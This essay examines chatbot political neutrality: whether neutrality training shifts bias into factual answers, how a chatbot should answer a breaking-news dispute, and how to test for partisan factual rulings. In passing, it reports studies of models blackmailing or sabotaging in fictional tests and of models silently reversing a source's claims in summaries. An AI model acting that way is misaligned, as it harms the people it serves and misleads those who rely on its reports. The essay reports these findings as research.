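Layered answers would suit a mixed question, such as whether the hypothetical shooting was justified, but somebody still has to decide which layer each claim belongs in. Even after the recording clearly shows the car turning away, a government that supports the officer could insist that the car's path is a "contested interpretation". A chatbot that obeyed would present a settled fact as a matter of opinion.

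Verdicts from rival authorities are also not always equally good evidence. A fact-checker who cannot contradict the government will endorse its account whether or not it is true, so the endorsement should not change how likely we think the account is.

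## Whether neutrality training moves bias into factual answers

A chatbot that has learned to withhold opinions can still slant what it presents as fact. Suppose that before neutrality training, a model says the officer in the invented shooting was wrong to fire. After the training, it gives no opinion of the officer but leaves out the evidence in his favour. The training may have caused that omission, or the model may have already been leaving out the same evidence.

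### What each hypothesis predicts

A model has a factual slant if it treats facts differently depending on which side they help, for example by leaving out facts that help one side or requiring more evidence for them. Neutrality training might move bias from opinions into factual answers, remove the opinions but leave an existing factual slant unchanged, or reduce both.

In this invented example, a model answers 100 political questions before training and again afterwards:

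| | Answers that push an opinion | Answers that slant the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30 | 20 |
| After, if bias moves into facts | 5 | 35 |
| After, if factual slant stays the same | 5 | 20 |
| After, if both shrink | 5 | 8 |

A test that scores only opinions can't distinguish the hypotheses, because they predict the same result for opinions. Testing only the finished model can't distinguish them either. If the factual slant stays the same, factual answers make up 20 of the 50 slanted answers before training (40%) and 20 of the 25 afterwards (80%). A critic who saw only the finished model would find most of its bias in its factual answers and might wrongly conclude that the training had put it there.

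Comparing finished models has a similar problem, because they differ in much more than their neutrality training. OpenAI found less political bias in its GPT-5 models than in GPT-4o and o3, but that comparison can't show which change in training was responsible. Wilde and colleagues found that the most accurate of four chatbots also had the strongest lean, which fits all three hypotheses. A good test would be to train two copies of one model on the same material, add neutrality examples for only one of them, and then ask both the same questions.

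### How a grader could move bias by accident

Neutrality training could move bias into factual answers even if the grader didn't favor slanted facts over fair ones. Suppose a model writes 100 practice answers to "Was the officer wrong to fire?" Fifty are fair, 30 push an opinion, and 20 give no opinion but slant the facts. The grader rejects the 30 that push an opinion and passes the rest. If training eliminates the rejected kind of answer and keeps the other two in proportion, answers with slanted facts will rise from 20% of the total to 29% (20/70).

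The training would then have reduced slanted answers of both kinds combined from 50% to 29% of all answers, but raised the share with slanted facts from 20% to 29%.

This result depends on what replaces the rejected answers. If the model learns to write fair answers in their place, slanted facts stay at 20%. If the grader also rejects slanted facts, their share falls. But a grader can easily miss them, since models are poor at recognising political slant.

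The calculation also applies only to questions that invite an opinion. Few answers to "Which way was the car moving?" would contain an opinion, so rejecting them would hardly change the mix of those left. Bias would move into factual rulings of that kind only if what the model learned from opinion questions carried over to factual questions.

### Models retrained for neutrality

Phan and colleagues came closest to testing whether neutrality training moves bias into factual answers. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, on about 1,000 prompts on American political topics. Half asked how good or bad a position or politician was, and half asked the model to describe a topic. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the model's answers during training, and GPT-5.5 graded the tests before and after.

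| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent framing of matched left and right topics | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness on matched topics | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Even-handedness on Anthropic's prompts | 82% | 98% |
| Refusals on those prompts | 4% | 0% |
| Answers to those prompts that raise opposing views | 39% | 43% |

The model's policy preferences also moved towards the centre, from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale built from simulated preferences of American politicians. Joe Biden scores −9.4 on this scale and Mitt Romney +9.5. Framing and opinions improved together, as we would expect if training reduced both kinds of bias.

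However, Phan and colleagues trained directly on framing. Their result shows that penalising slanted framing can reduce it, but not what happens when a developer penalises only opinions. Although the framing score covers selective use of facts, none of the measures in the table checks whether the model's statements are true.

The training reward didn't measure truth either. For each topic the model had to describe, Gemini wrote one answer with a left-wing spin and one with a right-wing spin. The grader judged where the model's answer fell between them. A helpful answer earned 12 points at the midpoint, 6 if it leaned slightly and 3 if it leaned strongly. A balanced answer that avoided taking a position earned 4.

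This could penalise accurate answers when the facts favour one side. Suppose the police recording clearly shows the car turning away, and only the left-wing answer mentions it. The grader might then judge an accurate account slightly left-leaning and give it 6 points, while giving 12 to a helpful answer that played down the recording. Phan and colleagues say their method targets only the contested differences between the two framings and maintains consensus positions. That would protect a well-established fact, but it would be less help on the day a recording comes out, before any consensus has formed.

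They also tested Claude Opus 4.7 with and without the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses in its own app. With the instructions, consistent framing rose from 39.3% to 50.8% and helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. Because both tests used the same model, this is good evidence that an instruction can improve one measure while worsening another. However, a drop in helpfulness is different from a slant in the facts.

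Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried to get fair answers from a model trained on slanted articles. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on political articles written from four viewpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. One version saw each article's correct viewpoint label, another saw shuffled labels, and a third saw none. In the test, they gave the model trained on labelled articles a new label, "UNBIASED".

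| Version | Even-handedness | Refusals | Gap in hedging between the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 49.8% | 3.8% | 1.67 |
| Shuffled labels | 49.4% | 3.5% | 1.69 |
| Correct labels | 64.8% | 0.5% | 1.31 |

All three measures improved with correct labels, so the gain in even-handedness did not come from more refusals or less equal hedging. But the original model scored 82% for even-handedness without this training, so the labels undid only about half of the damage from the slanted articles. Harris and colleagues used closely related Claude models to write the training articles and grade the results, and they treat the improvement as only a rough indication. They did not measure the accuracy of the answers.

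*Steering Towards Fairness* (2025), another attempt to reduce political bias, alters a model's internal activity while it writes. It measures bias and response quality but doesn't track individual facts. Lai and colleagues did track them, and found that training against bias also removed useful facts. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) asked models about historical events that the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China describe differently. The models favoured particular national accounts, and simple instructions to avoid bias had little effect. This fits the hypothesis that neutrality training leaves factual slant unchanged, although an instruction is a weaker intervention than training.

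No study found so far trains a model for political neutrality and then measures both its opinions and its accuracy on facts that help each side. The available evidence comes from experiments on related kinds of training.

### Side effects on reports and verdicts

Training for one purpose can change how a model reports facts. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in their main claim. One version agreed with what a model was likely to believe, and the other contradicted it. They asked models to summarise each document and counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim as written, with or without a separate disclaimer.

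Tülu 3, an open model with published versions from several stages of training, showed a large change. After its 70-billion-parameter version had learned from example answers, 90.9% of its summaries on safety topics, such as health misinformation and social bias, were faithful to the document. After further training on pairs of better and worse answers, only 36.3% were. The share of summaries that stated the opposite of the document without warning rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, while visible hedging rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

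Zahraei and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with and without the safety examples. Without those examples, the fully trained model summarized safety topics faithfully 7.5 percentage points more often. This is direct evidence that training a model to behave safely can make it misreport a source.

On subjective topics, which included political and moral questions, the gap between documents a model agreed with and those it disagreed with stayed near zero, whether or not the training included safety examples. Every tested model was faithful at least 86.6% of the time on those topics when asked for a plain summary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was an exception when asked to reason first, partly because it treated documents as parody or thought experiments. But it also did this to claims it agreed with, which looks more like general suspicion than political bias.

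Zahraei and colleagues conclude that a model must hold a confident belief before it overrides a source. A model has no belief about which way a car was moving last night, so there is little reason to expect it to reverse a report of the car's direction. It may have an outdated belief about who governs Venezuela, which a report of Nicolás Maduro's capture would contradict. The experiment did not include such a case.

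The most dramatic failures also depended on the style of the documents, which presented each claim as the finding of a large study. On 328 real posts containing health misinformation, silent reversals fell to 2 in 4,592 responses, and hedging became the main problem.

AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, asked models whether claims were true or false before and after post-training, which is all the training that follows a model's initial learning from a large body of text. In a side analysis, they took 552 politically neutral claims and labeled each claim's author "Proud Democrat" or "Proud Republican."

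Post-training made Llama-3.1 70B and Tülu-3 70B doubt claims with a Republican label more than claims with a Democratic one, and made OLMo-2 32B do the opposite. For a claim that a model considered equally likely to be true or false, these shifts were about 0.8, 2.6 and 1 percentage points respectively. Training also shifted models' reactions to an emoji of the author's favourite colour by up to 1.2 points, so the political shifts in Llama-3.1 and OLMo-2 were no larger than a shift in response to an irrelevant detail.

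These results give little support to the idea that training pushes all models' verdicts towards one party. Llama and Tülu started from the same base model, and AlDahoul and Zaki think that the base model, not the training recipe, determined the direction. But they tested post-training as a whole, which includes much besides neutrality training, and the claims they used had no political content.

Before-and-after tests can miss bias because training usually makes a model better at telling true claims from false ones. In one study, adjusting a smaller model's results for that improvement revealed a clear bias against people with lower-status jobs, even though the unadjusted change was close to zero.

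### Models trained only on truth

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) studied the reverse question, whether training for truthfulness affects political bias. They trained reward models, programs that score answers during a chatbot's training, to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four datasets: science questions, claims based on Wikipedia, questions designed to draw out false answers, and simple statements written by other AI models.

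They then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of four sets of facts and three model sizes. Larger models usually leaned further left.

The lean remained after Fulay and colleagues removed one possible cause, the political content they had found in the training data. Only about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others was political.

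The reward models might also have responded to writing style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, for example, a model could give both lower scores. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a simple program that tracked only short runs of words. It produced a similar lean on the AI-written facts but not on the other three datasets, so style may explain part of the result but probably not most of it.

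The reward models may have preferred some left-leaning statements because they were closer to established fact. The left lean was strong on climate and energy, where political positions often contain scientific claims. But it was also strong on labour unions, and the models preferred right-leaning statements on taxes and the death penalty. A difference in accuracy could explain some of those results, but Fulay and colleagues did not check the statements' accuracy. GPT-3.5 wrote all the pairs of statements and may also have stated one side's case better.

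The models could also have learned the association before any training on truth. If accurate science writing and left-leaning opinions often appear in the same kinds of text, rewarding one could raise the score of the other. All 12 combinations started from models in the Pythia family, which share the same initial training data, so they are not 12 independent confirmations. Repeating the experiment with other model families would provide more independent evidence. Phan and colleagues cite the finding but did not retest it, and no later replication has been found.

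If the result holds for chatbots, truth and political lean are linked closely enough that changing one can change the other. It would then be reasonable to worry that training for political balance might make a model less accurate on topics such as climate. But Fulay and colleagues trained models to be truthful and then measured their political lean. Their result doesn't show whether training for balance would affect accuracy, or by how much.

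### How far training carries over

Experiments at Anthropic suggest that training often changes less than a developer intends. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer or sabotaging a competitor's research. They first trained it on about 10,000 conversations in which the model behaved well in situations closely resembling the tests, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

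Training on examples in which the model also reasoned about its values cut the rate to about 3%. Conversations in which users asked for advice on their own ethical dilemmas worked equally well with 28 times less text. The model trained on these conversations also did better on a broader set of alignment tests, while training on near-copies of the original tests produced little improvement on other tests.

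Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems also reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. This suggests that training on reasons and character can carry over to situations that look quite different.

These findings suggest that the choice of examples matters a great deal in political neutrality training. A developer who trains on requests for opinions about abortion and gun control might get excellent results on similar requests without changing the slant in how the model describes a shooting. Explaining to the model why it should not sway people's politics might also improve its choice of facts. But the model could wrongly learn to avoid any fact that helps one side, including what a recording clearly shows.

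Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic also uses character training to teach political reticence, so the effects of that training may be similarly narrow.

Phan and colleagues found that their training carried over to Anthropic's differently worded prompts and also made the model value the lives of different racial and political groups more equally. But these tests measure equal treatment rather than accuracy.

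### Other sources of factual slant

A finished model's factual slant may come from the text it was trained on rather than from neutrality training. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) finds that models' political behaviour correlates strongly with their training text, but leaves the connection with factuality to future research. If the slant does come from that text, it should already be present before neutrality training.

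Post-training can also introduce political preferences. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven models before and after post-training by making them choose between countries in matched scenarios. Six shifted towards the country or region of their developer. A slant that first appears after post-training may therefore come from some part of it other than the neutrality training. This result is compatible with the finding about training text, because post-training uses text too and the two studies measured different things.

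The language of the question can also change the result. Mistral, a French company's model, favoured France only when asked in French, and *Clash of Languages* (2026) reports that political neutrality shifts with the language of the prompt. Tests before and after neutrality training therefore have to use the same language.

The reward models that grade answers during training are another possible source of bias. Fulay and colleagues found a left lean in three existing reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences. A model trained with such a grader could drift left on factual questions if the grader scores the left-leaning version of an accurate answer higher. Adding neutrality examples would not remove this source of bias if the same grader still scored everything else.

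Slant can also enter through the pages a chatbot retrieves. If it does, giving the model the same balanced set of pages should reduce the slant without retraining. Some apparent slant may also be a real difference in accuracy between the parties. A test can rule this out only by comparing claims that are equally true.

### The case for and against

Neutrality training could plausibly move bias from stated opinions into factual answers. Graders notice "I think the officer was wrong" far more easily than a missing fact, so training removes the obvious bias first. The underlying preference can survive, as it did when GPT-6.1 Sol had to name a candidate and chose mostly Democrats. After further training, Tülu 3 rarely hedged openly, but it became common for it to reverse what a source said without acknowledging the change. A similar shift could happen if developers rewarded answers for sounding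 neutral without checking which facts they left out.

However, training a model to stop giving opinions doesn't necessarily move its bias into factual answers. Even if a preference survives training, the factual slant could just as easily stay the same. In the experiments by Phan and colleagues and by Harris and colleagues, several kinds of unequal treatment shrank together. Training on safety distorted reports on safety topics but barely changed reports on political topics.

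The effect probably depends most on the type of question. If a grader rejects only opinions, training could quite plausibly lead a model to give more slanted facts when a question invites an opinion. For a direct factual question, such as which way a car was moving, that habit would have to spread to a kind of question that the training may not have included, and Anthropic's findings make this less likely. Any slant in answers to direct questions is therefore more likely to stay the same, though this is still a guess.

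Developers could settle much of this question with models they already have. AlDahoul and Zaki could not test how training had changed Claude, GPT or Gemini because the companies do not release the versions from before post-training. Outside researchers can run that test only on open models, whose neutrality training may differ from that of the chatbots most people use.

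## Whether to refuse, attribute, hedge or rule

However a developer trains a model, people will ask it on the first evening whether the car in the invented shooting was heading for the officer. A chatbot could give any of five kinds of answer:

| Kind of answer | What the chatbot might write |
|---|---|
| Refusal | I can't discuss this shooting. Please check your local news. |
| Each side's claim | The police chief said the driver steered at the officer. Two witnesses said the car was turning away. |
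| Balanced summary | Some politicians accept the police account and call the shooting self-defence. Others believe the witnesses and call it murder. |
| Graded verdict | The public evidence does not yet show which way the car was moving: two witnesses say it was turning away, while the police chief, who was not there but may have seen the officer's recording, says it was heading for the officer. Releasing that recording would probably settle the question. |
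| Flat ruling | The car was turning away from the officer. |

Refusal is right when any answer would probably mislead, for example when a search in the first few minutes finds only rumours. The refusal should cover as little as possible. After Charlie Kirk's killing, that would have meant declining only to name the killer.

Reporting each side's claim is accurate whichever way the car was going, so it suits the first hour, when statements may be all that anyone has. But readers can't tell how reliable each statement is. A balanced summary suits the question of whether the law should change, but it does little to show which way the car was going, because politicians who were not there add opinions, not evidence.

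A graded verdict is best when the evidence is incomplete or in conflict, as it is on the first evening. Readers also learn from it what to look for next. Once the recording clearly shows the car turning away, a flat ruling is right and a graded verdict would be evasive. A flat ruling on whether the driver died is also right on the first evening, even if there is a popular rumour that protesters staged the shooting. In less clear cases, when to rule depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

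The question "Was the shooting justified?" needs a mix of these responses. The chatbot could state the city's law on when an officer may shoot, then explain that the officer's case would be stronger if the car was heading for him and weaker if it was turning away. It can leave the moral question to the user.

### Rules for broadcasters and encyclopaedia editors

Broadcasters faced this problem long before chatbots did. Ofcom, Britain's broadcasting regulator, requires news to have "due accuracy" and "due impartiality". Ofcom's *Section five* (2021) defines "due" as appropriate to the subject and the programme, so broadcasters need not give every view equal time or include every argument. They must not misrepresent facts, and they should normally correct significant mistakes quickly. A newsreader following these rules could report plainly what the recording showed, even though only one side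 would welcome it.

Since September 2025, the BBC's own guidelines have made impartiality the top priority, ahead of accuracy, according to Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*. The two should seldom conflict if impartiality only has to be "due", because a broadcaster can then treat a settled fact as settled.

Ofcom allows broadcasters to achieve impartiality on many political subjects over a series of programmes. That allowance would not suit chatbots. Someone who asks a chatbot about the shooting may read one answer and never return, so that answer has to be fair on its own.

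Green (2023), in *The BBC and impartiality*, compares the BBC's position with a court judgment after a civil trial. The comparison is helpful because a judge can be impartial and still find for one side. But a judge rules after both sides have presented their evidence, and if that evidence is too weak, the side with the burden of proof loses. On the evening a story breaks, a chatbot has had no such hearing and has no agreed rule about which account should lose when the evidence is weak.

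Under Wikipedia's due weight principle, editors give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources. They state undisputed facts plainly and attribute seriously disputed claims. This works well for subjects that scholars have studied for years. In the first hours after a shooting, however, prominence may reflect only who spoke first. If forty sites carry the police chief's statement and two carry interviews with the witnesses, an answer that follows the volume of coverage will favour the police. Editors can reduce this problem by following another Wikipedia rule and counting all copies of a wire story as one source.

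Wikipedia's "Don't jump the gun" essay, which is advice from editors and not official policy, recommends waiting for reliable sources to confirm the details of a breaking event. If a group claims responsibility for an attack, editors should report that as a claim, not as fact. An encyclopaedia has no deadline, so its editors can wait. A chatbot's user wants an answer now, but the chatbot can still separate claims from facts.

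### Misleading balance and early certainty

Balance can mislead when the evidence strongly favours one side. According to Duck of Minerva's *Can the news ever be impartial?*, the BBC gave the impression during the Brexit campaign that both sides had sound economic reasons, although most economists thought leaving the European Union would harm the economy. The BBC had to report the Leave campaign's claims, but listeners could have concluded that economists were evenly divided.

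People also disagree about whether impartiality requires equal scrutiny. Michael Prescott, a former adviser to the BBC, thought that a critical documentary about Donald Trump called for an "equally aggressive" one about Kamala Harris. Prospect's *The BBC has bigger impartiality problems than its coverage of Trump* rejects that equivalence, though it accepts that the BBC was wrong to edit the Trump film as it did. Equal scrutiny makes little sense if only one candidate has done something that deserves it. But outsiders can check Prescott's standard more easily, because the alternative requires them to trust the BBC's judgement about who deserves scrutiny.

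The case for caution is that confident early claims have often been wrong. After Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, some news outlets published reports of rapes, robberies and drownings that proved groundless. Some of the false information came from the city's mayor and police chief, according to the News Literacy Project's *News Lit Tips*. Wikipedia's "Don't jump the gun" essay lists other examples. Many people speculated that Islamists had carried out the 2011 attacks in Norway, but the attacker was a right-wing extremist. When a gunman shot police officers in Dallas in 2016, news outlets repeated police announcements that there were two snipers and circulated a picture of an innocent man.

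These cases show that attribution is not enough. "Police say there were two snipers" would have been an accurate report of a false statement. A graded verdict would have added that the claim came only from the police and that nobody had confirmed it. The cases can't show how often early reports are wrong, because they were chosen for the essay as examples of error.

The objection to balance and the case for caution are compatible. Economists had months to study Brexit before the vote, while reporters in Dallas had minutes. A chatbot can avoid both false balance and premature rulings by accurately describing how strong the evidence is. This is hard for current models, which often favour one side even after identifying the evidence as mixed.

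### How verdicts change readers' beliefs

The case for ruling on a factual dispute instead of quoting both sides depends partly on whether readers learn more from a ruling. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) provides some indirect evidence. The researchers showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true, and asked either whether they believed each one or whether they would share it.

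Some participants also saw fact-checks by people, which opened with a plain statement such as "The above claim is True." These participants were better at telling true headlines from false ones. The gap between the shares of true and false headlines they believed was 18 percentage points wider than for people who saw no fact-checks. Most of the improvement came from greater belief in true headlines.

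This supports giving readers a clear verdict when the verdict is correct, but it does not show that a verdict works better than quoting both sides, because no group saw a version that only quoted both sides. The fact-checks also included comments on the publisher's reputation, which may have contributed to the effect.

In a part of the experiment from March 2023, other participants saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, which had no web search. The model gave uncertain answers about 13 of the 20 true headlines and 2 of the 20 false ones. Its uncertain answers raised belief in those two false headlines by 9 points. When it wrongly called true headlines false, belief in them fell by 13 points.

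The result for uncertain answers is weak evidence about hedging in general, because it comes from two headlines. The wording may also have mattered, since ChatGPT's uncertain answers often included "It is possible that", which could make a false claim sound more plausible. A graded verdict should describe the evidence instead.

In July 2026, *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (He, Horne and Nevo) reported two experiments, with 705 Americans in total, using a chatbot that could search the web. One version of GPT-5.1 was set up to take a left-leaning outlook and search left-leaning news outlets, and another to take a right-leaning outlook and search right-leaning outlets. Both could also use fact-checking sites. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, asked a chatbot about each headline and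 then rated it again. The chatbot had to begin its answer with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable".

The table shows the average change in trust, with the first experiment before the second:

| Chatbot's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.93, +1.09 | −0.78, −0.85 |
| Wrong | −0.96, −1.02 | +0.45, +0.27 |
| "Unverifiable" | −0.63, +0.19 | −0.49, −0.66 |

When the chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust fell by about as much as a correct verdict would have raised it. The chatbot's politics made little difference, but in the first experiment by He and colleagues, true headlines that favoured the other side gained less trust when participants saw the chatbot as politically distant from them. There was no such pattern for false headlines.

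Everyone used a chatbot before the second rating, so some of these changes may have come from participants thinking about the headlines again. The headlines the chatbot got wrong may also have been unusual. Even so, participants did not ignore its mistakes. A chatbot that guesses about the car is therefore likely to mislead some users, including some who don't share its apparent politics.

The "Unverifiable" verdicts usually lowered trust, but the changes were not always statistically significant, and trust in true headlines moved in opposite directions in the two experiments. A hedge can therefore change beliefs too, which isn't always harmful. He and colleagues used headlines already known to be true or false, so a loss of trust in a true one was a bad result. But on the first evening after the shooting, someone who is certain of the police account should become less certain. Neither experiment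 tested whether naming the missing evidence, such as an unreleased recording, helps readers more than the word "Unverifiable".

### AI-written notes on X

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran a field test on X to measure what people thought of AI-written corrections. Their system wrote Community Notes, which need approval across political lines. Grok searched for evidence, with instructions to find sources from across the political spectrum. GPT-5 mini then decided whether to write a note and, if so, wrote it. It declined on 6.9% of the posts it considered for lack of evidence, and on another 29.0% because people were unlikely to find the post misleading.

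From November 2025 to January 2026, the system published 1,614 notes. Li and Bakker used about 108,000 ratings to compare them with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same set of posts. A rating of "helpful" counted as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. In a model that adjusted for differences between notes and raters, the AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than the human notes among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters.

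X publicly showed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones, partly because AI systems could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it. Their notes usually arrived later and received fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18. The difference in how many would have qualified for public display was not statistically significant.

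Raters could also give reasons. These are the shares of less favourable ratings that gave each one, averaged across posts with both kinds of note:

| Reason | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Opinion or speculation | 22.4% | 26.7% |
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |

The AI notes did better on tone, but the small difference in "incorrect" ratings was not statistically significant. The test measured whether people found the notes helpful and did not check their accuracy. Raters often marked an AI note "not needed" because the system had treated a joke, satire or a personal opinion as a factual claim. A chatbot makes a similar mistake when it gives a factual ruling on a question of value.

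The test is also a limited guide to the first hour after a shooting. A system that writes notes can skip a post when the evidence is thin, and few people will notice, but a chatbot's user is waiting for a reply. Li and Bakker themselves think human writers are better equipped for rapidly evolving events.

### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that no answer can be completely neutral. Taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger, and a moderate position is still a political position. A model also learns from text and human ratings that contain biases. These arguments are stronger for questions of value than for factual questions such as the path a car took, which doesn't depend on anyone's politics. But they still apply to choosing which facts to mention.

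Fisher and colleagues conclude that developers should approximate neutrality, and they propose eight techniques. Some work much better than others on a factual dispute:

| Technique | Meaning | Effect on the question about the car |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Give no answer | Leaves the most widely repeated account unchallenged |
| Avoidance | Give related information instead | Stating only when officers may shoot could sound like a defence of this officer |
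| Reasonable pluralism | Present all reasonable views | Fair on the first evening, misleading once the recording settles the matter |
| Output transparency | Give a biased answer and label the bias | A label does not make a wrong answer right |
| Uniform neutrality | Treat users and comparable political topics consistently | Prevents favouritism, but the answers could be consistently wrong |
| Reflective neutrality | Match each user's own bias | Tells opposing users different things about the same car |
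| System transparency | Publish the system's biases | Helps users decide how far to trust it, but corrects nothing |
| Neutrality through diversity | Offer many systems with different biases | Gives users conflicting verdicts and no means of choosing between them |

Uniform neutrality is the most useful of these for factual rulings because it could require the same evidence threshold whichever side a claim helps. Reflective neutrality is the least suitable because the direction the car went does not depend on the user's politics, though a user might reasonably want a chatbot that shares their values.

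Fisher and colleagues compare the techniques by utility, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency. Accuracy is not a separate criterion, which makes the comparison less useful for questions of fact. They do acknowledge that pluralism can make weak views seem as credible as strong ones.

Their example decision tree for choosing a technique has the same problem. If a question concerns contested facts, the next step is to judge whether the user is asking in good faith. If so, the model gives several viewpoints when a balanced overview is feasible. If not, it refuses. The tree has no step for judging how far the evidence settles the matter, so a debunked conspiracy theory and an open question about last night's shooting can get the same treatment.

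Fisher and colleagues asked ten models about 17 American political conspiracy theories, using two versions of the questions, one of them in bad faith. No model refused the bad-faith version, but DeepSeek's R1 avoided a direct answer for 76% of the theories. GPT-4o gave several viewpoints for 82% of the theories in both versions. These figures are rough, because GPT-4o also classified the answers, and human reviewers agreed with its classifications only 59% of the time on the bad-faith questions.

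For good-faith questions, the scoring counted several viewpoints as the desired response and a direct answer as a departure from it. That is sensible when someone asks for the arguments on both sides of a theory, as in some prompts, but it would be a poor rule when someone asks whether a debunked theory is true.

Refusing bad-faith questions is also risky. Suppose a user asks, "How long can they hide that he drove straight at the officer?" The question sounds hostile, but the user may have believed the police chief. A refusal would leave the loaded premise uncorrected and might look to the user like part of the cover-up. The tree would work better for factual disputes if its first question were about the evidence. Hostile and curious users would then get the same account of what the evidence shows.

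## How to test for partisanship in factual rulings

A chatbot that judges claims by the evidence should give the same verdict whichever political side a claim helps. Counting its verdicts can't test this, since even a fair checker may rule against one party more often. A better test would take five steps: separate factual claims from other kinds, replay the evidence in the order it appeared, collect a verdict and a probability, swap the political sides, and score the chatbot's choice of facts and words separately from its accuracy. This proposal combines parts of published studies and remains untried as a whole.

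### Separating the claims

One sentence can contain several claims. "The driver drove at the officer, so the shooting was justified" contains at least four:

| Claim | Kind | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| The car was moving towards the officer | Fact | Against the evidence |
| The driver meant to hit him | Fact about intention | Against the evidence, which will usually be weaker |
| The law allowed the officer to fire | Legal | Against the law and any decision by a prosecutor or court |
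| The officer was right to fire | Value | For even-handedness, not truth |

Wilde and colleagues have published usable rules for splitting an answer into claims. Under these rules, a tester keeps a claim only if it stands alone, is specific enough to check, makes a single assertion and preserves the meaning of the original answer. The last rule matters most for breaking news. A tester who shortened "police say the car was heading for the officer" to "the car was heading for the officer" would turn an accurate attribution into a factual ruling.

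Sorting the claims can itself introduce bias, because someone who labels an unwelcome fact as a "value" exempts it from checking. Two people with opposing politics should therefore sort each claim without knowing which chatbot wrote it, and the tester should report the claims the two disagree on separately.

### Replaying the evidence

The tester would next give the model only the evidence that was public at a given hour. For the invented shooting, the first packet might contain the police chief's statement, the second would add the two witnesses' accounts, and one for the fourth day would add the officer's recording. The model would read saved copies of pages instead of searching the live web, where later reports would reveal the outcome.

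Dating the pages takes care because news sites update their articles. *LEAF* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, has a useful rule of dating a description by when its latest detail became public. An article published on the first evening but later updated to mention the recording would therefore belong in the fourth day's packet.

*LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is a test of this kind, built from 737 news events in November 2025. An AI model wrote 4,392 claims about the events, and people checked the claims. Models then judged each claim as real, fake or ambiguous using evidence from up to three days before the event, up to the day itself, and up to three days after. The correct label depended on the evidence available at the time, so a true claim could be "ambiguous" at first and "real" later.

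Accuracy at a single moment can mislead. The first row of this table shows the score of an imaginary program that always answers "ambiguous":

| Model | Correct with evidence from three days before | Correct with evidence up to the day |
|---|---|---|
| Always "ambiguous" | 84% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 76% |

Xu and colleagues describe Llama 3.1 8B as aware of uncertainty, but it did worse than the imaginary program on the early evidence and was right only half the time on the day. It may simply have overused "ambiguous". Llama 3.3 70B did the opposite, ruling long before it had grounds to. Only GPT-5.2 did well both on the early evidence and on the day.

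*LiveFact* tracks evidence at intervals too long for a shooting, where the evidence can change several times in an evening. Its models also read page titles, not full articles. A test of breaking news would need hourly packets of evidence with the full text, and the people who set the correct verdict for each packet should not know how the story ended. Otherwise they might count a lucky guess as correct.

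### A verdict and a probability

After reading a packet, the model would answer the user's question in ordinary prose. It would then choose one of the four standard verdicts, from "supported" to "not enough evidence", and state the probability that the claim is true. The prose should come first because a fixed format can change how a model behaves. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) let models answer freely for that reason in *Polistemics*, which tested how models describe political parties' positions.

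A fixed field for the verdict is still necessary, because software often misreads prose. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (2026) compared reading a specially marked line with searching the prose, using questions about parties for which the prompt already contained the correct answer. Reading the marked line recovered that answer 95.6% of the time, and searching the prose recovered it 72.3% of the time. Errors of that size could easily look like political inconsistency. The tester should also check by hand that the verdict in the field matches the prose, since users see only the prose.

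A model may give a probability of 50% because it has no evidence or because it has strong evidence on both sides, and its verdict should distinguish the two. The model could also label which side each passage supports and how strongly, as the judging model in Pavlíček and colleagues' system does. The tester could then check whether the model gives the same passage less weight when it supports the other side.

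The Brier score measures how close the probabilities came to the truth. For the claims that help side A, it is

Brier score for A = (1/*n*) Σ (*p* − *o*)²

The sum covers all *n* of those claims. For each claim, *p* is the model's probability that it is true, and *o* is 1 if it turned out to be true and 0 if false. A perfect score is 0, and a model that gave every claim a probability of 50% would score 0.25. The tester would calculate the same score for side B and compare the two scores.

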